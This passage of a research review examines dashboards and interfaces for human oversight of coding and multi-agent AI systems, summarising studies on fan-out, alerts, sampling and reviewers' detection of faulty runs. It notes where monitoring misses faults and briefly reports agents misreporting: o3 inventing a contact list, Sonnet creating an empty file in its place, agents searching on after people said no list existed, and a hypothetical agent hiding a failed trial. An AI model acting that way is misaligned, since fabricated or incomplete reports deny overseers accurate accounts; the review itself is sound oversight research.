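In the example, one minute of waiting reduces the fan-out from 5 to 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4. A minute spent recalling what the agent was doing has the same effect, because it makes the interaction a minute longer. If an agent waits nine minutes because nobody has noticed its question, the fan-out falls to 12/(3 + 9) + 1 = 2.

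The formula treats all waiting alike, even though recalling takes up the overseer's time and an unnoticed question does not. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as a cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they were queuing behind another drone, and 264 seconds when the person had not noticed that they needed attention. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

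More help did not always reduce waiting. One version of the display predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule, but people using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Another version armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the person objected within 30 seconds, but waiting still reduced the estimated capacity by 36%. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the experiment shows that a display can distract people from what it is supposed to help them watch.

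Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example without waiting, each agent takes up 3 of every 15 minutes, or 20% of the overseer's time. Three agents would therefore keep the overseer busy 60% of the time, which is below that limit, and five would take up all of it.

### When agents depend on one another

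Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, used neglect times to predict the performance of robot teams "under certain independence assumptions". Those assumptions matter because the formula gives each agent its own neglect time, but one agent's action can shorten another's neglect time.

This happened in the online shop, where A changed the prices less than three minutes after B read them at 10:02. From then on B needed help, but it kept working and looked productive. An overseer who relied on a neglect time of 12 minutes would have returned to B at 10:14, two minutes after B announced that the faulty checkout was finished.

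Dependence can also make interactions longer. Suppose that after dealing with one agent, the overseer has to spend half a minute telling each of the others what has changed:

| Agents | Minutes per interaction | Fan-out | Enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 | 3.4 | No |
| 4 | 3 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 3.7 | No |
| 3 | 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 | 4.0 | Yes |

The overseer can now manage three agents instead of five. If the agents tell each other about changes, the overseer saves the time spent relaying them but has to check that the updates arrived, and the formula has no term for this checking. The formula is most useful for separate tasks, such as parallel coding sessions that are largely unrelated.

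### Five practices for parallel coding

The 14 developers interviewed for ParallelPilot mostly started extra sessions to use the time they would otherwise spend waiting for an agent. One, who ran five or six sessions at a time, was almost always redirecting an agent or answering its question, much as the formula predicts for someone at the limit.

Long and colleagues grouped the developers' ways of coping into five practices, whose initials spell PILOT:

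| Practice | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| Plan | Broke the work into tasks that could run side by side, and often chose one to watch closely |
| Isolate | Kept agents away from each other's code, which 11 of the 14 did by dividing up the code or the tasks |
| Log | Recorded instructions, decisions and results, which seven did in text files |
| Observe | Arranged their windows to keep track of every agent |
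| Triage | Worked out which agent needed them first |

Planning and isolating agents' work makes the agents less dependent on each other. One developer let sessions overlap and found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have. Logging helps a person return to an agent more quickly. Another developer, after concentrating on one window, could not remember or find the instructions they had given the agent in the other.

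Observing and triaging reduce how long agents wait unnoticed. The developers usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. For example, one deployment should have taken two or three minutes but was still running after ten. They most often missed questions and errors, the two signals that needed an immediate response.

### From log to alert

ParallelPilot's dashboard automates much of the observing and triaging. It builds its cards and alerts from the agents' logs in four steps:

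1. A background program checks for new conversation records from GitHub Copilot every two seconds and saves a copy.
2. A small language model, gpt-5-mini, writes a medium-length account of the session's decisions and progress, and a one-line summary for the agent's card.
3. A larger model, gpt-5.6-sol, searches the raw logs for the same four signals, treating long inactivity as a delay.
4. The card then blinks or prompts the developer to check the work, and a blinking card also displays a one-line explanation.

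The card links to the session's account and to the agent's own terminal, where the developer answers questions. Without the explanation on the card, the developer would have to work out why the alert appeared. Olsen and Goodrich warned that automatic selection could, for this reason, increase the time people need to understand a robot's situation.

A language model checks logs for the four signals, and it can miss a question or raise a false alarm. Even if it made no mistakes, it would detect only agents that have stopped, hit an error or reported success, so it would not have alerted anyone to the prices in the online shop.

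### What the ParallelPilot study found

Sixteen developers from one company tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Unlike the people in the AgentGUI study, they supervised agents that were still working. Each developer worked on a dating app and a shopping app for up to 20 minutes each, using ParallelPilot for one and Copilot alone for the other. With Copilot alone, they could still open several sessions, plan with the assistant and keep notes. The researchers varied the order and which app went with which tool.

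Each app came with six tickets, which are short descriptions of a feature to build. Two tickets required changes to the same file, two had to be done in a particular order, and the other two were independent.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
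| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, out of 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

People finished about 36% more tickets in about 16% less time, so the number of tickets per minute rose by 63%. The improvements in tickets finished, tickets per minute, peak number of agents, noticing and tracking effort were statistically significant. The small changes in control and in success at redirecting agents were not, but a modest improvement could easily go undetected in a study of 16 people.

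The rating for noticing is self-reported. The researchers did not time how long agents waited for an answer, which would have shown directly whether the alerts reduced unnoticed waiting.

The increase in the peak number of agents is also hard to interpret. ParallelPilot's planner suggests three agents by default, and 15 of the 16 participants described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel coding, so some may have run about three agents because the plan suggested it. Participants estimated that in future they could comfortably supervise an average of 4.0 agents with ParallelPilot and 2.6 without it, but nobody tested those estimates.

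Long and colleagues tested the planner, logs and dashboard together, so the dashboard may account for only part of the gain. Better planning alone could have prevented conflicts and allowed more agents to start at once. Participants also watched a five-minute video about the five practices before using ParallelPilot. Six of the eight who used it first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, for example by asking the assistant which tasks shared files. This suggests that some of the benefit came from knowing what to ask, and the carryover may have reduced the measured difference between working with and without ParallelPilot.

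Twenty minutes is too short to show how well people recover after a long break or keep track of agents for a whole day. The participants also didn't have to review code or merge the agents' changes. The researchers checked that each ticket reported as finished matched a change in the code, but they didn't measure how well the participants verified the agents' work. In the earlier example, a five-minute review after each stretch of work would reduce the fan-out from 5 to 12/(3 + 5) + 1 = 2.5, so a gain measured without review could be much smaller in a team that reads its code before using it.

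The agents mostly did not talk to each other, and each worked in its own copy of the code. The study therefore supports status alerts for largely separate sessions but provides no evidence about teams whose agents exchange messages and negotiate.

In interviews, some participants explained why noticing more had not given them more control. Without ParallelPilot, they stayed familiar with the work because they had to reconstruct what an agent was doing each time they returned to it. When they used ParallelPilot, they followed overall progress but knew less about the details. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting what the agents had done. Developers can learn from an alert that an agent has a question, but they still have to know enough about the code to answer it well.

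### Choosing which agents to look at

A dashboard with a card for each agent works for three agents but not for 300. Olsen and Goodrich compared three ways to choose which robot to attend to next, using security cameras as an analogy for two of them.

The software can show each robot in turn, like a guard's screen that cycles through the cameras. The guard doesn't have to choose what to watch, but an intruder can slip past one camera while the screen shows another. Alternatively, the software can summarize every robot and let the person choose, which takes longer as the number of robots grows. It can also calculate which robot most needs attention and show that one first. This saves the most effort if the calculation is good, but a bad calculation may be worse than taking turns. For example, ranking cameras by movement will show waving trees throughout a storm, and ranking robots by lack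 of progress will keep showing a robot that the person should abandon because its wheel is broken.

Ranked alerts for agents have the same weakness. A list ranked by errors will keep an agent that retries an impossible command at the top and agent B, which made no visible error, at the bottom. Mistakes in automatic fault-finding also carry over into any ranking based on it.

False alarms become a serious burden when few agents need help. Suppose 5 of 100 agents need it, and the software detects 90% of them but also raises an alarm for 10% of the others. It will raise about 14 alarms, and nine or ten of them will be false. If each alarm takes 3 minutes to handle, the overseer will need about 42 minutes.

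Grouping alerts by cause reduces the number of things the overseer has to look at. If 40 agents have stopped because the same password has expired, the overseer needs only one alert with a count of 40. But if the software groups all stopped agents together, the count will hide a single agent with a different and more serious problem.

Sampling can find problems that produce no alert. The overseer picks some runs at random and reads them, whether or not the software has flagged them. If a fault affects a share *f* of all runs, the chance that a sample of *n* runs contains at least one example is

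1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 5% of runs, a sample of 20 runs has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty run, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. If the fault occurs in 1% of runs, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance. Sampling therefore works much better for common faults than for rare ones, and the overseer still has to recognise the fault when reading the run.

Sampling individual agents is a poor way to find coordination failures. An overseer who opens the records of 10 agents out of 100 at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing both sides of a given exchange. Randomly sampling whole teams, or exchanges with the records of everyone involved, would keep both sides' records in the sample.

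### A map of 103 papers

*AI Scientist Mission Control* (AIMC; Pal and Mueller, 2026) combines grouping, a map and a ranking in a tool for work that no one has time to read in full. Its case study uses FARS, a multi-agent system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. FARS produced more than 166 papers in just over 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. The case study covers the first 103 papers and reviews of them by an automated reviewer.

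The tool's semantic map shows each paper as a dot and places similar papers near each other. The software compares papers using embeddings, the lists of numbers that AgentLens also uses to compare meanings. A dot's colour shows the paper's review score, and its size shows how unusual the paper is within the collection. Four versions of the map, from the earliest papers to the latest, show the research spreading into areas that had been nearly empty.

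An overseer could use such a map to notice that a system keeps returning to one topic, or to pick papers from different areas to read. The distances on the map are only a rough guide, because the layout changes with the embedding model and the settings. Two papers on the same subject can also be close together even if one is sound and the other is wrong.

A language model extracted criticisms from the reviews, and the researchers checked them and sorted them into standard categories. The tool then draws a network that links weaknesses found in the same papers. Weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and insufficient statistical checks were more common in papers that scored below 5 than in the rest. Seeing these patterns could help an overseer fix a recurring fault in the system instead of correcting one paper at a time. But the same automated reviews supplied both the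 scores and the criticisms, so the association between these weaknesses and low scores may partly reflect how the reviewer justifies a low score.

The tool also ranks papers by novelty and by review score, which Pal and Mueller call impact. To calculate novelty, it takes each of a paper's keywords, divides 1 by the keyword's frequency in the collection, and averages the results. A paper whose three keywords have frequencies of 1, 4 and 20 would score

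(1/1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 ≈ 0.43

A paper whose keywords have frequencies of 20, 25 and 50 would score about 0.04. Rare keywords raise the score, so a badly chosen keyword that appears nowhere else could make an ordinary paper look original. The measure also compares papers only with others from FARS, so an idea that looks new may already be familiar elsewhere.

The median novelty and the median review score divide the papers into four groups. Pal and Mueller recommend expert review for papers that are high on both, and further checks for unusual papers with low scores. Because the dividing lines are medians, about half of the papers will always count as novel and about half as high-impact, however good the collection is. About three quarters of the review scores fall between 5 and 6, so a small error by the automated reviewer could easily move a paper from one group to another.

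Pal and Mueller have evaluated the tool only in this one case study and have not tested it with experts, so there is no evidence yet that its recommendations lead people to better papers or more serious faults than a random selection would. They acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the automated reviews may compound each other. An easy first test would be to have experts read some papers from each of the four groups without knowing which group each came from.

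The map shows what the agents produced, but not what they sent each other. If the agent running an experiment left a failed trial out of its report to the agent writing the paper, the map would show only the finished paper, possibly with a good score. Pal and Mueller suggest adding execution traces and experiment logs, which would let an overseer follow a suspicious paper back to the exchange where it went wrong.

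### What commercial dashboards count

Commercial monitoring tools usually summarise many runs as counts. Honeycomb and HoneyHive both count model calls, tool calls and failures, and HoneyHive also counts handoffs. Tools built on OpenTelemetry's conventions can also count agents, conversations and tokens.

These counts help users find an agent that costs too much or fails too often. Only one of them, the handoff count, concerns what passes between agents, and it doesn't show whether the receiving agent got what it needed. Messages between peer agents are mixed in with the tool calls.

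The recorded events from the online shop would add up to four agents, seven messages, four file writes, two file reads and no errors. If B had read the prices again and charged customers correctly, the totals would have differed only by a third file read, so nobody could tell from them which version of the shop was overcharging customers.

The number of agents breaking the earlier rule about rereading changed files would be more useful. An overseer of 100 agents could check it as quickly as a count of errors. In the shop, it would have risen from zero to one at 10:05:09, more than six minutes before B wrote the checkout.

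## Do these interfaces improve people's judgement or only their speed and confidence?

Most studies of these interfaces report that people work faster with them or feel surer of their answers. It is less clear that people get better at judging whether the agents' work is sound. In the most direct test so far, people caught the same number of wrong answers with a redesigned interface as with the existing one. They caught these errors sooner on average, but were also more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

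### What each measure can show

An overseer's main decision is whether to accept a run or look into it further. Researchers have several ways to measure how well an interface supports that decision:

| Measure | What it is | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long a person takes to answer or decide | Whether the decision was right, since people who stop checking are also fast |
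| Accuracy | The share of all decisions that were right | Which kind of mistake people made |
| Failures detected | The share of real faults that people found | How often they also flagged sound work |
| False alarms | The share of sound runs that people flagged | How many faults they let through |
| Confidence | How sure people say they are | Whether they have good reason to be |
| Workload | The effort, time pressure and frustration people report | Whether the display became clearer or people checked less |
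| Situation awareness | Whether people know what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next | Whether they would step in in time |

Detection and false-alarm rates need to be read together, because someone who flags every run will detect every failure. In *The More the Better?* (2026), three AI agents that divided up six requirements in a financial review caught more defects than a single agent but also raised more false alarms, and the two effects largely cancelled out. The study could measure false alarms because it included material known to be free of defects. The DiLLS study could measure neither detection nor false alarms, because Sheng and colleagues had no list of the real failures.

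Situation awareness is the measure closest to live monitoring. Researchers can test it by pausing a task and asking people questions about the task. In the online shop at 10:06, an overseer with good situation awareness would know that A had rewritten the price file, realise that B still had the old prices, and expect the checkout to be wrong. None of the agent studies compared below tested people this way. The ParallelPilot study came closest by asking people to rate how well they noticed agents that needed help.

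### A faster interface that misses the same faults

Suppose an overseer has to review 100 runs, 10 of which are faulty. The invented figures below compare the results of using an old interface, using a new one, and approving every run without reading it.

| | Old interface | New interface | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per run | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.8 | – |
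| Faulty runs flagged | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sound runs flagged by mistake | 9 of 90 | 3 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 93% | 90% |
| Faulty runs approved | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The new interface lets through as many faulty runs as the old one, but it would look like a clear success in a study that reported only time, confidence and accuracy. Accuracy improves only because there are fewer false alarms. It is also a poor measure when faults are rare, because approving every run scores higher than careful work with the old interface.

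The saved time could still improve oversight. The overseer could use the 200 minutes to recheck 66 of the 91 approved runs, which on average would include about three of the four missed faults. But the overseer might miss those faults again for the same reason, and higher confidence makes a recheck less likely.

### How people missed errors in Magentic-UI

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. The interface shows the agent's plan, a written account of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

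In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, saving a list of tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The person and agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

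Small errors changed the results. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log showed three items added to the cart when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed the log. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

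Participants also found the record long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter presentations. Each person judged finished answers, two wrong and one right with each design:

| Design | Success on wrong answers | Success on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
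| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants used the designs on different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. Still, the flowchart's low score is a reason for caution about diagrams of agents' work. Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows whether the steps make sense, but an agent can still carry out a sensible step incorrectly.

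### Testing the redesigned interface

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it uncertain, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. A second list gave the agent's assumptions, such as choosing the most common breed when a question about dogs didn't specify one. Clicking an item took the reader to the matching text and a highlighted screenshot.

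Twelve new participants judged eight finished answers, four with the existing display and four with the redesign. In each set, two answers were right and two were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks appeared with each display. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| Measure | Existing display | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
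| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected by mistake | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

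The last two rows may matter more than the overall rise in confidence. With the existing display, reviewers were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so low confidence was a useful sign that a decision needed a second look. That difference disappeared with the redesign, so a manager who rechecked only the decisions reviewers felt unsure about would have caught fewer of the mistakes.

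Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the size of each effect as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and then corrects for small samples. For confidence in wrong answers that people accepted, the calculation is

(4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 ≈ 0.88

and the correction reduces this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

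| Effect of the redesign | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time to detect a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, and only barely, so the saving of 41 seconds on detected errors is uncertain too. The last interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 22 missed errors as independent although they came from at most 12 people. The interval for accuracy is consistent with a large improvement or a moderate decline. The study is therefore good evidence that speed and confidence can improve without better detection, but it can't show that this design never helps.

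### Why confidence might rise without better detection

The ticks are the most likely explanation. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand to imitate what software might produce, and they based it on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. The redesign therefore made the agent's claims easier to read but added no independent evidence that they were true.

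People already tend to rely on indirect signs when they judge AI systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. It also describes experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to tell them what the agent would do.

Participants in the Magentic-UI study often checked what was easy to check, such as repeating the arithmetic or comparing a screenshot with the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Things the agent hadn't done were harder to see. One participant could confirm individual facts but had no way to tell whether the agent's search was complete.

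The study's set-up may also have hidden a benefit of the redesign. Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which could have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. The redesign also took time to learn, and people who had used it for weeks might have done better.

In the online shop, the software would have put a green tick next to the requirement "the checkout sends amounts in cents", because B's code multiplies every price by 100. The list of assumptions would have been more useful, but only if the software had detected that B was assuming prices.json is in euros. The overseer would then have had one specific thing to check.

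### Why checking often fails to find a fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined more closely what people do before they accept faulty work. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

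Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34. Nearly everyone did some checking, so the problem wasn't simply that people trusted the agent and moved on:

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
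| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Another two participants fixed the defect without going through all of these stages, which brings the total to 28.

One task shows why ordinary checks were not enough. The code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. Agent C's test of the shop's checkout, which used a made-up price, was inadequate for a similar reason.

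The most cases in the table, 25, dropped out between the first two stages because people checked nothing specific to the task. An interface could help by listing what nobody has tested. Five more dropped out because people had evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. Displaying the same evidence more clearly might not fix that.

The study's results also make time harder to use as a measure. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time went on the repair, but an interface that makes people faster could be cutting useful checking as well as wasted searching, and the average time wouldn't show the difference.

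People fixed hidden defects more often when they had just seen the agent fail. They fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had the correct task in between, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, studies in which half of the answers are wrong will overestimate how well people check ordinary work, where most runs are sound.

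### A study in which accuracy did improve

The strongest evidence that these interfaces improve judgement comes from VibeTrace, a tool by Yan and colleagues that draws a coding agent's actions as a branching path of icons and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about a different recorded run. They saw five runs in VibeTrace and five as terminal output. Their accuracy was 95% with VibeTrace and 76% with the terminal, and their average time was 44 seconds with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the terminal. Both differences were statistically significant.

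The VibeTrace and Magentic-UI studies tested different things, so their results don't contradict each other. The VibeTrace questions asked what had happened, where an error was or what had caused it. Anyone asked what caused an error already knows there is one. The Magentic-UI participants had to decide whether anything was wrong, and the faults were in answers that looked complete. A red icon helps someone find a failed command, but no command failed when the agent estimated the aquarium's youth price.

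There is fairly good evidence that a clear picture of a run helps people answer questions about it. AgentGUI and AgentLens produced similar results. Such a picture may also help people notice faults that nobody has pointed out, but the main evidence for this is the DiLLS study, in which the failures were not confirmed.

### How the studies compare

| Study | People | Compared with | Runs | Did agents interact? | Was finding a coordination failure an outcome? |
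|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger | 6, then 8 | A reduced version, then nothing | Recorded, with reruns | Yes | No, people described or corrected errors in general |
| DiLLS | 12 | The same logs in time order | Recorded | Yes | Not separately, any failure counted |
| InconLens | 5 | Nothing | Recorded | Yes | No, ratings and interviews |
| AgentLens | 14 | Map replay with text logs | Recorded | Yes | No, people traced behaviour and its causes |
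| VIRT-LAB | 12 | Nothing | People's own simulations | Yes | No, ratings and interviews |
| GOD | None | Nothing | Live simulation | Yes | No, software checked the agents' answers |
| AgentGUI | 8 | The agent's own trace viewer | Recorded | No | No, questions about one agent's run |
| ParallelPilot | 16 | Copilot alone | Live | Hardly | No, tasks finished and ratings |
| VibeTrace | 20 | Terminal output | Recorded | Not part of the test | No, multiple-choice questions |
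| Magentic-UI redesign | 12 | The existing display | Recorded | Not part of the test | No, right and wrong answers |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 | No other interface | Live | No | No, planted defects in code |

None of these studies separately measured whether people could find a failure that arose between agents. Only one study planted faults, and it had a single agent.

Most of the samples are too small to reveal anything but a large effect on how well people detect errors, which matters especially when a study reports no difference. The Magentic-UI study had 24 wrong answers per display, so it could easily have missed an improvement that would be valuable to someone reviewing thousands of runs.

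Some studies compared the new interface with raw text or a cut-down version of the same tool. Beating these baselines shows that some structure is better than none, but not that the new design is better than the trace viewers people already use. The studies of AgentGUI, ParallelPilot and the Magentic-UI redesign used more realistic baselines, each either an existing tool or a close copy of its display.

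In every comparison in the table, the designers of the new interface also ran the study. They chose the runs and the questions, and could easily have favoured tasks that suit their design without meaning to. Participants can often tell which version is new, and may rate it generously. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested their own design, but they reported that it didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, so these biases are less likely to explain their main result.

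Many participants were developers or other people with experience of agents. *MUSE* (2026) notes that the tools are also largely for people who build and debug agent systems. A developer usually starts from a failed run and wants to know why it failed, while a safety overseer may have hundreds of runs that were all reported as successful and has to decide which to doubt. Being good at debugging therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will be good at oversight.

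Most of the comparisons in the table also tested only how people review finished runs, so they provide little evidence about whether a display helps people prevent a fault. Review is one of four kinds of oversight that Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) identified in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. The others are setting controls in advance, planning with the agent and monitoring it as it works.

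Small design studies are defensible because they serve another purpose, which is to show designers early on what confuses people and which features they use. Five or twelve people can reveal a great deal about that. While developing *InconLens*, the researchers learned that experts found one dense chart overwhelming, and replaced it with a simpler flow of key steps. A large trial of the first version would have wasted money. The interviews and prototypes also gave Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues their reason to test a list of assumptions.

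This defence is sound as long as the conclusions match the study. *InconLens* goes too far when it suggests that its five interviews are evidence of more accurate diagnosis, because the study never scored a diagnosis. Participants did say the tool saved them time and gave them a clearer way to work, which is useful to know before running a larger test.

### Advice from a government-funded framework

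Organisations that use agents now can't wait for larger trials. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, offer them practical advice. They wrote this framework at the Gradient Institute, with funding from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Three of its recommendations concern the problem that no single log contains the full history of a decision:

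- **Readable handoffs.** Each handoff between agents should have a standard summary for the overseer, with the objective, the sender, the receiver, the delegated task and the relevant context.
- **An interaction graph.** Overseers should have a view of how information moves between agents.
- **Reconstruction tests.** Reviewers should regularly take a sample of finished workflows and explain what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in.

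For the reconstruction tests, Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how accurate the reviewer's explanation is, how long it takes, how many handoffs the reviewer misses and how confident they are. Measuring confidence and accuracy together would reveal the problem seen with the Magentic-UI redesign, and counting missed handoffs would test something the studies in the table left out. In the shop, a good reconstruction would mention that A rewrote the price file after B had read it. However, a reviewer may understand the sequence of events without recognising that it caused a fault. Nearly everyone also knows to look carefully during a test.

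The framework separately recommends that organisations slip known faults into the normal stream of work, count how many the reviewers catch, and compare the result with what reviewers catch when they have enough time. This measures detection directly and under a realistic workload. The framework also suggests limiting how much each reviewer handles and watching for signs of overload, such as very short viewing times.

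The advice is sensible, but the framework offers little evidence that it works. Its only citation for the interaction graph is a monitoring company's explanation of how OpenTelemetry's tracing works, and it cites nothing for readable handoffs or reconstruction tests. The warning that people check less carefully when they have too much to review has better support, from older research on automation. Reid and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent's readable explanation may not reflect its actual reasoning.

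AI Village, where agents have their own computers and share files and a group chat, provides an example of a failure between agents. An OpenAI model called o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents found the file and took it as proof that the list existed. Over four days, four agents each spent more than eight hours searching for the list.

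Reid and colleagues argue that a readable record of file changes would have exposed the empty file as suspicious, because it had no source. The record might also have shown how the mistake spread. A better display could have helped someone find the file sooner, but detection was only part of the problem, because the agents kept searching even after people had repeatedly told them there was no list.

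### Tests with planted errors

No published study appears to have planted coordination failures in agents' work and measured whether people find them. Two papers from November 2026 come close in different ways.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 errors were inserted into a research paper written by an agent, and machine-learning researchers were asked to find problems within an hour. All reviewers received the paper and its code, and some could also question an audit agent. Because the planted errors are known, this design can measure detection properly. But the errors were in the paper's claims, so a reviewer could do well without learning anything about how agents had worked together.

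*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) studied errors that arose naturally when a person worked with several agents. In three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents the paper calls "cogs". Other members of the team caught some of the rest, and 40% to 55% of all corrections involved more than one agent. These figures probably overstate how well the team caught errors, since an error that nobody noticed is hard to count. They also don't isolate the effect of any display.

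Zhou and colleagues damaged messages between agents and recorded what went wrong. Their experiment had no human overseers, so it doesn't show how many of the silent failures a person would have caught with a chat log, a message diagram or a network graph. A better test could reuse the same faults with people monitoring the agents through each interface.
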